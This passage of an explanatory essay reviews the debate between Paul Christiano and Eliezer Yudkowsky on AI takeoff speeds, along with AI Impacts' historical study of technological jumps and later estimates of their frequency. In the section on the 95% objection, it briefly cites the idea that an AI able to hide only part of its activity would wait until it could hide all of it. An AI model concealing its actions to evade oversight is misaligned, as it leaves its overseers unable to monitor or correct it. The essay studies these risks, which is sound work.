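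Christiano asked for historical examples of a secret sauce, and Yudkowsky offered several, including nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. They discussed AlphaGo the most. In their discussion with Cotra, Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind rated the best later version of AlphaGo about 3,200 points above the top program of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in about five, which would put it eleven years ahead of the trend. Christiano thought extra computing power and flaws in the ratings explained some of the gap, and his best guess was a lead of about ten years.

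The jump in computer Go was a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. Christiano attributed it to how few people had been working on Go. Progress sped up when a large laboratory entered a field where one programmer could previously set the record, and he did not expect the same to happen in an industry that had already spent enormous sums. He explained the Wright brothers in a similar way. Their aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, which is also why so few people were trying to build one.

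The atomic bomb fits Christiano's view less well, and he called it about the outer limit of what he could imagine for AI. Even so, the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars in today's money, and the United States, which paid for it, accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Christiano thought that after a few more years and a similar amount of extra spending, the bomb delivered significantly, but not absurdly, more destruction per dollar.

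Yudkowsky thought AI progress could still be surprising despite heavy investment, because the money might go to the wrong approaches. Companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI in general and still neglect one odd approach, until somebody put a billion dollars into it before anyone else had tried a hundred million. He thought much of the history of technology looked like this, with advances coming from someone who knew something that the crowd did not.

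The most important disagreement here is probably whether any such secret remains, which depends partly on the AI industry. The larger the number of competent developers and the more approaches they try, the less likely they are to miss a cheap and powerful idea. Christiano accepted that his forecast depended on this, and said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

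### Self-improvement and the chain reaction

In 2018, Christiano's main answer to the argument from recursive self-improvement was that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback does not work like that. He gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999.

The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. To find how many neutrons remain after *n* generations, multiply the starting number by the factor *n* times. Starting from 1, the results are:

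| Multiplication factor | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1.000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 22,000 |

The lowest and highest factors differ by only 0.2%, but after 10,000 generations one reaction has practically died out and the other is almost 500 million times as large. Yudkowsky is clearly right that a small, smooth change in a cause can make an enormous difference to the result, so "mediocre before great" does not imply years of useful warning. He added that people took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely able to build AI, which is almost no time by the standards of evolution.

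But the table also shows that after a hundred generations, the two reactions differ by only about a fifth. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. Neutrons can get through that many very quickly, but a laboratory that needed three months to produce each new AI system would take 173 years. Its doubling time would fall to about 22 months at a factor of 1.1 and three months at a factor of 2. The speed of AI progress therefore depends heavily on how long a generation lasts and how quickly the factor rises once it has passed 1, neither of which can be inferred from the chain reaction.

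AI research also differs from an isolated reactor because people keep adding improvements from outside. Suppose each human improvement lets AI contribute *k* more of the same size, which lead to another *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, total progress comes to 1/(1 − *k*) times what people did themselves, which is twice as much when *k* is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9, and a hundred times when it is 0.99. Physicists can use the same effect to judge how close a reactor is to criticality. If *k* rises gradually, AI should speed up research a great deal before it can keep improving without people. But if a single new system raises *k* from 0.3 to 1.5, nobody will see the stages in between.

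Christiano argued that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at AI research. If that took a year, the next doubling might take six months and the one after three months. He asked why AI would not overtake human researchers until it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when it could already overtake them while doubling still took a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to give the question a clear meaning. He asked when exactly the intelligence of early humans had been just as fast as evolution.

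Christiano gave his best answer in the discussion with Cotra. He said that an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence in two hours must come after one that could do it in two years. Yudkowsky agreed, but did not accept that the two-year AI would come more than two years earlier. Christiano's natural guess was that the time an AI would need halves each year. Getting from two years to two hours takes thirteen halvings, so on that guess the slower AI would arrive thirteen years earlier and reach superintelligence long before anyone could build the faster one.

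Cotra described the remaining disagreement in terms of how long an AI would need to reach superintelligence on its own. A very weak AI would never get there, but at some level of ability the time needed becomes finite. Yudkowsky expected it to be short as soon as it became finite, while Christiano expected it to start out long and then shrink.

Yudkowsky's own example, the chain reaction, favours Christiano on this point. To grow a millionfold, a chain reaction needs about 13,800 generations at a factor of 1.001, about 1,400 at 1.01, 145 at 1.1 and 20 at 2. If the factor rises smoothly past 1, growth is therefore very slow at first and then speeds up. A sudden explosion happens only if the factor rises quickly through the values just above 1, or if generations are so short that even 13,800 of them pass quickly. Yudkowsky may have reasons to expect one or the other, but they have to come from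 facts about AI rather than from this example.

Christiano thought a second, higher threshold mattered more, the point at which AI improves faster than human civilisation does. He suggested that GPT-3, with a little engineering, might already be able to improve itself, only far more slowly than civilisation does. He granted that its computers would break down before it learned to repair them. But he expected AI to be able to repair its computers faster than they break long before it reached the higher threshold, and he thought only reaching that threshold would change who is in charge. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would manage to improve itself even with about a billion times as long to think as the AI systems of thirty years later.

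AI Impacts' reply on self-improvement is weaker than Christiano's. It pointed out that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, and said it knew of no strong reason to think AI self-improvement would be different. But Yudkowsky had argued in detail that AI is unusual because the system being improved also does the improving. AI Impacts said that quantitative models predicting very fast growth in intelligence could change its mind.

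Christiano also said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. The abilities that had built up in the meantime would all take effect at once, so the takeoff could be abrupt even if AI itself had improved steadily.

### Does 95% of the technology have 10% of the impact?

Yudkowsky thought that much of *Takeoff speeds* relied on the intuition, which he considered false, that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. He said that no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas had come out a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions, and that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon.

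He saw several ways that gradual progress could lead to a sudden jump. A small technical advance can bring a large gain in ability, as he thought it had with AlphaGo. A gain in ability can also have no effect until it passes some barrier in the outside world. A car that drives itself well in 99% of road situations is almost useless if the law requires it to handle the rest. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters when testing and approval take most of the time. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything.

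AI Impacts considered arguments of this kind in 2018 under the name "payoff thresholds". For example, boats might improve steadily for centuries and then suddenly be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered that people put more effort into crossing a threshold when doing so is valuable. Suppose existing guns fired bullets at 100 metres a second, and guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. It would be far better but also far more expensive when it arrived, so buyers would get no sudden leap in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously per dollar.

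AI Impacts presented this as a theoretical argument and did not know how well history supports it. The argument also gives less reason to expect gradual gains in power than gradual gains in profit. In the example, muzzle speed still jumps from 100 to 500 metres a second, and an army that buys the new guns can defeat one that does not. Whether an AI gives somebody a decisive strategic advantage depends mainly on what it can do, not on whether it was worth the price. The argument does suggest that such a jump would be expensive, which makes it harder for a small group to achieve one unnoticed.

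When Yudkowsky raised the 95% objection, Christiano said he had no strong view about how much of the technology an earlier system would contain. He claimed that whatever the world-ending AI does, earlier systems would have been able to do practically the same thing. That makes the comparisons with Amazon and Bitcoin less relevant, since they are about shared ideas, not similar performance. But it also means that he needs separate evidence for his second premise, because the fact that most inventions build on earlier ones doesn't support it.

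Christiano's evidence was that products rarely go from useless to hugely valuable in one step. He and Yudkowsky argued over Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant of 2021. Christiano expected it to bring in less than $10 million a year at first, and then perhaps to double in value every year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two years. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had proved people like Christiano wrong, while making few predictions that could be proved wrong. Yudkowsky answered that his confident beliefs were about the last stage of AI development, and that he knew much less about the years before it.

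By the end of the first exchange, Christiano had learned that Yudkowsky did not expect a sudden influx of money before a world-ending AI, because he thought regulation would prevent most AI from having much effect on the economy. This made Yudkowsky's position harder to test. In Yudkowsky's view, the company that ended the world might already have the technology for a truly self-driving car but still be a few years from getting it approved. Christiano thought this gave too much weight to heavily regulated industries such as housing and medicine. He expected rapid growth to begin with factories, computer chips, solar panels and power lines, and doubted that every country would forbid it. Cotra added that AI could bring huge gains in logistics and in software and hardware research, where customers would hardly notice it.

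Regulation could also make growth figures lag behind AI's abilities. This weakens Christiano's growth test, because the four-year doubling might never come, but it does not show that those abilities will jump. A laboratory's staff could watch them grow month by month even if economists could not. Yudkowsky also expected AI to kill everybody even if Christiano was right about the economy.

### How much can other technologies tell us?

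Yudkowsky complained that *Takeoff speeds* treats smooth progress as the default and then shows that each argument for a jump might fail. He said someone could write the reverse essay, starting from a fast takeoff and finding possible faults in each argument against it. The complaint is fair unless there is independent evidence for the default. Christiano and AI Impacts thought the history of technology provided that evidence.

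In the discussion published by Christiano and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Rohin Shah argued about how far that history applies to AI. Bensinger imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would one day allow them to build a bomb that could destroy a city. To estimate what else such a bomb might do, they would have to think about the physics, and the sizes of past boats and buildings would be almost no help. He also compared using base rates for AI to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops do not sell books. He argued that once you know you are dealing with something like a new kind of human, you should reason from what humans have done.

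Shah thought forecasters should start from a base rate, though he accepted that details can outweigh it. If one technology in twenty had made a sudden and important leap, he would start with about a 5% chance for the next one and revise it as he learned more. "Entirely new physics" would justify a large revision. He saw nothing comparable in AI, where human-level systems might just be larger versions of existing ones. He would not expect anything special to happen the first time somebody built a bridge longer than ten metres, and he was not convinced that human-level intelligence was a different kind of milestone.

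Shah's method seems right, and it requires Yudkowsky's side to give a specific reason to think that the step to general intelligence is unlike earlier steps in AI. The human case is such a reason, but a weaker one if Christiano is right about what natural selection was favouring. Ngo suggested that even if AI has little in common with steam engines, past inventions also show how often people have great insights and how often they exaggerate the difference between an old technology and a new one.

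AI Impacts left inventions that were the first of their kind out of its base rate. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, takes the number of those scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by its measure, but trivial. AGI might also be the first of its kind, and might already be very powerful when it first appears. AI Impacts replied that if a new invention really matters, some broader measure that people were already improving should jump as well. For example, an AI that suddenly revolutionised the economy would increase the ability to turn resources into profit. This check is sensible, but it would find a jump only once the AI was in use.

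AI Impacts called its conclusion an open question and listed many findings that would make it think a jump more likely. One was evidence that important technologies tend to be powerful from the start. Another was evidence that human abilities fall within a very narrow range, so that AI could quickly go from worse than everyone to better than everyone. A third was a substantial jump in recent AI on a measure that people had already been working to improve. AI Impacts had heard that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning several board games, might be an example, but had not investigated. It had also not finished searching the history of technology for jumps, and when it published the list it had confirmed only around five worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

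## How often does technology advance in jumps?

By April 2020, AI Impacts had searched much more of the history of technology than when it published its list of arguments, and had found ten events that each pushed some measure of progress more than a century ahead of a clear trend. Katja Grace concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The study moderately supports the view that AI progress will be continuous, because most of the trends contained no clear jump of that size even though the researchers had picked them because they seemed to contain jumps. But it counts only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, and AI improves so quickly that a dangerous jump might be worth much less than ten years.

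### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) starts with technologies that someone suspected had advanced in a jump. For each one, the researchers chose a measure it might have improved, such as the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and collected its past record values. They worked out how fast the record had been rising and how many years the new technology's gain would have taken at that rate. Then they subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record.

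In their example, the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new invention now raises it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the invention brought a jump of 95 years. If the same gain had come after a century without progress, the jump would be zero, because the field would only have caught up with its trend.

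Many technologies improve by a steady percentage, and for those the calculation uses doublings. If a measure doubles every twenty years and an invention suddenly makes it eight times as high, the gain equals three doublings, or sixty years of progress at the earlier rate.

According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts' researchers treated every trend as a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly showed something else. They called a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and a bigger one large. Sparse or noisy earlier data could easily make an unremarkable record look like a jump, so they called a jump "robust" only if one of them judged that it clearly broke an established trend.

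The size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which the researchers used for comparison, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Even a much larger ship built at the same time would have been early by about the same amount, because the curve predicted ships of infinite size by the late 1860s.

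The choice of scale also affects whether an advance counts as a jump. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere studied record times for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend when he measured the time, and 27.5 years ahead when he measured its logarithm. Only the logarithmic figure meets AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

### The ten clearest jumps

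AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of more than ten years. Thirty-nine of these were worth more than a century, but the researchers judged most of the 88 not to be robust. Only 14 were both large and robust. They occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, and came from ten events, some of which moved more than one trend:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
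|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
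| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

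Nuclear weapons were the biggest of these jumps. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, kilogram for kilogram, to twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful. The earlier progress was two doublings, or one every five hundred years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, which would have taken more than five thousand years at that pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about seven thousand years from the full data, and more than three thousand with other ways of drawing the trend.

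The reason for the jump is mostly physical. Grace (2015) pointed out in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear reactions typically store about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. Even the least energetic nuclear material stores about a thousand times as much as the most energetic chemical one, with nothing in between, so nobody could have reached the atomic bomb through a series of slightly better explosives. A jump in AI would be most worrying if intelligence had a similar gap, and Bensinger and Shah disagreed about whether it does.

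The atomic bomb did not bring a similar jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, while each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace. That figure rises to $111,000 if the Manhattan Project's development costs are spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. This fits AI Impacts' argument that a sudden gain in performance tends to be expensive. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, not a whole weapon.

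Computer chess is a good example of smooth progress. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs against each other, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the trend is so smooth that a point four years ahead of it, in 2008, stands out. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunications also rose without any ten-year jumps.

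An invention's fame is a bad guide to whether it made a jump, because some inventions famous for changing the world barely changed the measured trends. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and an earlier drug had already improved treatment so much that people called it a "magic bullet". Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 probably advanced the amount of cotton cleaned per worker by 10 to 25 years, though the data are poor, and American cotton production was already rising just as steeply before it.

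### How steady progress produces a jump

The Atlantic flight of 1919 shows that gradual progress can be followed by a sudden jump, in this case one equal to centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Passenger liners had been getting a little faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about sixteen hours. Their average speed was around four times that of the fastest liner.

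Aeroplanes had become fast gradually, however. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little for AI Impacts to count. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Although aeroplanes gained both speed and range over the next sixteen years, the extra speed didn't show up in the Atlantic record until one could make the 1,600-mile crossing, and then it all showed up at once.

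Intercontinental missiles had an even stricter threshold. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must go fast to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at the best angle to travel a distance *R* covers the ground at a speed of √(*gR*/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, that is about 7,000 knots. The record-holding aircraft in 1945 flew at 288 knots. The first missile able to cross the ocean therefore had to be more than twenty times as fast as that aircraft, even if rockets had improved by a tiny amount each month. Grace thought an observer could have predicted the jump by tracking rocket speeds as they approached the speed needed to cross the ocean.

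The way a record is defined can also create a threshold. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 took sixteen hours to transmit a 98-word message. It was far faster than a ship for a single sentence, but slower for a message of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found a jump of two thousand years because it measured how fast a 140-character message could be sent.

AI could cross thresholds of this kind, like Yudkowsky's self-driving car that is almost useless until it can handle every situation. Outsiders would see a jump, but the developers would have had many weaker versions to study, just as the engineers of 1919 had plenty of experience with aeroplanes. If the developers were also watching the right measures, a threshold jump would be much less worrying for alignment than one like the atomic bomb's, although the rest of society could still be unprepared for it.

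### How low is the base rate?

In 2018, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low". Grace later explained why she had revised her view. At first, many of the jumps people suggested turned out not to be jumps, and she took this as a sign that few existed. Then better suggestions came in, and the team found jumps where it had not been looking. A more systematic method also picked up many that were hard to see on a graph, though Grace was unsure how much those mattered.

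Each trend in the study averaged 0.001 large and robust jumps a year. If AI progress followed a single typical trend from the study, the chance of such a jump would be about 0.1% in any given year and about 2% over twenty years.

But in the same data, large and robust jumps made up an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. If a measure rises from 0 to 100 and jumps once, from 40 to 54, there is a 14% chance that the jump passes a level picked at random from that range. The level that matters most in the dispute over takeoff is roughly human ability. A starting estimate of the chance that AI will leap past that level should be closer to 14% than to 0.1%, which is the chance of a jump in a particular year.

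Both figures are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of things that might have jumped, from a public bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and a Google Images search for abrupt graphs. It favored the cases that looked most promising and had good data, and had not finished examining about fifty others. The researchers wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, and they said their results could serve only as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. They also studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which is a smaller bias in the other direction.

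The frequency of jumps depended heavily on what was measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and these had two jumps between them, neither large. This fits Christiano's argument, because people put more effort into improving what they really want. Six trends are very few, though, and the danger from an AI may lie in a feature that nobody was aiming for, such as a programming assistant's skill at hacking.

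Some of the ten events reflect ambition more than technological progress. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, noted that many ship and building records were broken mainly because somebody had the money and the desire to build something huge with existing methods. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Grace suspected that the Paris Gun, which the Germans built mostly to frighten Parisians, had been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. A similar jump in AI would require a sudden increase in spending, which Christiano thought unlikely in an industry already so well funded.

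If AI did make a large jump, faster progress would probably follow. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, such a change coincided with a jump. Grace described this pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the breakthrough of the late 1980s it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A lasting change of pace can also occur without any jump that meets the ten-year minimum. The land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year until jet-propelled cars arrived, and then it rose by 164 miles an hour each year. Records fell so quickly that none was ten years ahead of the long-run trend.

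Korzekwa, who had worked on the study, also noticed that the first version of a major technology is nearly always terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic by steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. Later versions usually improved quickly. He thought an AI with an important new ability would probably be poor at first too, and that a much more valuable or dangerous one would follow soon. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns was mostly wrong.

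This pattern would greatly help developers, because they could safely find faults in a bad first version. The clearest exception Korzekwa knew of is again the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials, so it solved many practical problems before testing anything. A secret government race to build superintelligence might skip the harmless prototype for similar reasons.

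### Fifty technologies from a list

Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking fifty technologies, from candle making to spaceflight, from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen entries for their jumps. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called the jumps in 12 of the fifty (24%) big, including those in printing, aluminium and radar.

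Sempere did not require his twelve big jumps to meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust ones, but he guessed that a third of them would. That leaves four technologies in fifty, or about 10% after generous rounding. A member of AI Impacts checked the guess against eight technologies that both had examined. Sempere had listed seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found three of those seven to be large and robust. Applying that proportion to Sempere's twelve gives about five in fifty. The two estimates are close, but they depend on very few cases, and Sempere thought that requiring jumps to be robust excluded real ones for which good data no longer exist. He was surprised, for instance, that AI Impacts had not counted the fall in book prices after the printing press.

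He also looked at when jumps happen. Excluding printing, the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. He therefore gave a technology that jumps at all about a 1% chance of doing so in any one year. Multiplying this by the 10% of technologies that ever make a large and robust jump gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The match is less impressive than it looks, because his figure would be about ten times lower if he had counted from the first mention of each technology.

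For AI, Sempere raised his estimate from the 10% he got from the fifty technologies to about 30%, with a 2% chance a year if a jump ever comes. He did so partly because GPT-3 might already have been a jump. He said the adjustment was not principled and that more thought might change it substantially. Someone with a different view of AI could just as easily have lowered the estimate.

Rohin Shah, by contrast, found 24% reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought a jump around human-level AI was much less likely. He argued that this point covers only a short part of the progress curve, so a 5% chance of a jump there is compatible with a 24% chance overall. He also expected that sixty years of work on AI had used up many of the easy discoveries, and the jump that pessimists feared was larger than those on Sempere's list. Together, these reasons put his estimate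 far below 5%, before he allowed for the chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong.

Shah also doubted several of the cases. Petroleum use rose abruptly from about 1850, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one. He wanted to know instead whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances had jumped. Another reader made a similar point about the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, which appeared in 1959. The number of calculations a dollar could buy kept rising at almost the same rate as before.

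Whether AI counts as an old technology is open to dispute. A commenter in another discussion observed that a technology's first few key innovations tend to bring bigger jumps than later ones. Early aeroplanes improved in great leaps, while new airliners are only modestly better than their predecessors. If AGI requires a few new ideas of that importance, it will arrive early in its own development, and the sixty years of work on AI that Shah cites offer less reassurance. If it mostly requires larger versions of existing systems, AI is already closer to the later stage, when improvements are smaller.

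One reader of Sempere's results called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress "almost completely useless" for AI risk. He argued that a historian with enough hindsight and archives can find some measure on which anything progressed smoothly. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but few people experienced the pandemic as gradual. He thought a better question was whether events moved too fast for other large groups to make decisions about them. Large ships may have developed continuously in Europe, for example, but the Aztecs had no chance to see the intermediate models.

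Sempere replied that he had not been looking for smooth curves. Radar improved through many versions during the Second World War, each a little less bad than the last, but he still counted it as a jump because it all happened so fast. He added that if he had explained away some jumps, the true rate would be higher than 24%.

The critic is right that "continuous" means little until somebody specifies what is being measured and who is observing it, but the word can still be useful. For alignment, the most important observers are the developers, who need to have studied a slightly weaker system before they build a dangerous one. If they have, progress was continuous in a sense that helps them, even if it seems sudden to everyone else. Governments and the public need a separate kind of continuity, which depends on what the developers release or disclose.

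### Jumps in the world economy

The historical check of Christiano's growth test has some of the same problems. AI Impacts took its estimates of world output from Wikipedia, which took most of them from one economist, J. Bradford DeLong. The two exceptions AI Impacts found were the doublings of output around the start of agriculture and between 4000 and 3000 BC.

The evidence for the earlier case is an extrapolation. Output had taken about 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and doubling required growth of $1.8 billion. At that pace, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, well over the 24,000 that would have made the agricultural doubling unexceptional. Output also doubled within 300 years after 1300, although it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. This near miss is not on the list because output had doubled within an earlier period of 1,200 years and then declined.

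The two exceptions occurred over twelve thousand years, but output doubled only about fifteen times in that period, from a few billion dollars to over a hundred trillion. Sudden accelerations are therefore not extremely rare per doubling. However, both happened when the economy took at least a thousand years to double, and neither involved a technology that could spread across the world in a day. They show that growth can speed up more abruptly than Christiano's slow takeoff allows, but they barely help estimate how likely AI is to cause such an acceleration.

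### Jumps too small to count

AI Impacts' ten-year minimum is sensible for bridges and ships, which improved slowly. For a technology that improves as fast as AI, it excludes jumps that could matter enormously, because the same number of years is a much bigger gain on a steep trend:

| Earlier trend | Gain worth three years | Gain worth ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 2% a year | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
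| Doubles every ten years | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| Doubles every two years | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| Doubles every year | 8 times | About 1,000 times |
| Doubles every six months | 64 times | About 1 million times |

If AI capability doubled every year, a new system eight times as capable as the trend predicted would be only three years ahead of the trend. An advance of that size would not be among the 88 jumps, let alone the ten clearest. In the invented laboratory from the first section, where scores rose by 25% a month, three years of progress would multiply scores by about 3,000.

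One commenter on Sempere's work offered an example as evidence against a jump. He imagined that the United States had secretly run an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years. It would have cost about a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the largest known projects, which cost about $100 million. The computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing so quickly that, by his calculation, the secret project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. Under AI Impacts' rules this would not be even a moderate jump, but a government with such a lead might well have a decisive strategic advantage.

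The ten-year minimum for a jump affects how the study describes AI. In 2018, AI Impacts had used a 2007 rise in chess ratings, worth a little over five years of progress, as an example of a discontinuity. In the finished study, chess has no jumps. The only other AI trend in the study was image recognition, which included AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and helped make deep learning the dominant method in AI. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, and the researchers had just two earlier years of results to compare it with. Neither AI trend therefore has a ten-year jump, even though one includes the event that changed the field more than any other in its decade.

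These data don't show how common jumps of two or three years are, and Grace left the distribution of smaller steps for later research. For developers who rely on iteration, the number of years matters less than how far a new system exceeds the best one they have studied. If a laboratory normally trains two generations of AI a year, a three-year jump skips six of them, and its researchers lose the chance to find and fix faults in those systems.

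## Who changed their minds, and by how much?

Between 2018 and 2020, many specialists in AI risk became less confident that one AI system would suddenly leap ahead of all others. Nobody seems to have asked the same people how likely they thought such a leap was both before and after this change, so its size is uncertain. The best single figure comes from an August 2020 survey, in which 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of how likely a scenario like the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was. AI researchers in general gave almost the same answers to related questions in 2016 and 2023, and the typical researcher had never expected a very fast takeoff.

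### Readers of the 2018 essays

The comments under Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* record a few changes of mind. One reader moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff, mostly because of the section on chimpanzees. The reader had not noticed how little natural selection had favoured general intelligence in them. The reader had also assumed that anyone who expected a slow takeoff must underestimate what AI could eventually do, and dropped that assumption because of Christiano's point that a slow takeoff brings more change, sooner. Another commenter remained unsure but now found a continuous takeoff plausible.

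A third reader, who already knew Christiano's view, moved away from continuity because a careful defence of it was less convincing than they had expected. This was a sensible response, since a case that is weaker than expected is evidence against its conclusion. Christiano agreed, saying that people who knew his views should move away from them about half the time when they heard his arguments.

A later reviewer of the essay thought its arguments had significantly shifted many people's opinions. The reviewer didn't say how many, and people persuaded by an essay are probably more likely to review it.

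People who expected a fast takeoff were slow to answer. In his first comments on Grace's list, reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky thanked her for raising the level of debate and said he hoped to spell out his objections soon. He did not reply to Christiano in detail until 2021. In 2019, fourteen months after the two essays, one reader asked online where the rebuttals were. The reader explained that the longer none appeared, the less weight one should give to the mere fact that some people expected a fast takeoff. Some of the change in views during these years may therefore have been a response to the lack of rebuttals.

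Closer study of the arguments did not always make gradual progress seem more likely. Ngo wrote in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that working through Christiano's answer about chimpanzees moved him slightly towards a very fast takeoff. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### New arguments for the same worry

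In 2019, Tom Adamczewski, working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, examined how the published case for worrying about AI had changed. He found that the early case combined a focus on alignment, the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) was likely. Christiano and Grace kept the focus on alignment but dropped the jump. They argued that if people fail to solve alignment before advanced AIs spread through the economy, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future. Adamczewski thought they had not decided whether to call this an existential risk.

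Other writers also dropped alignment and worried instead that people would misuse AI, that AI would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. Adamczewski thought these dangers were rarely existential and found the newer arguments generally less detailed than the old ones.

A change in what people publish may not reflect a change in what they believe. In another online discussion, one participant reasoned that if the old arguments had been sound, researchers would have refined them instead of making new ones. Another replied that writing about a new problem does not mean rejecting an older one. The reply seems right, since few people have a reason to publish the argument of *Superintelligence* a second time. A commenter on Adamczewski's analysis also suspected that many people who worried about a jump in AI progress had never thought it more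 likely than not. If such a person's estimate fell from 30% to 15%, their opinion would have changed a lot, but their work might not change.

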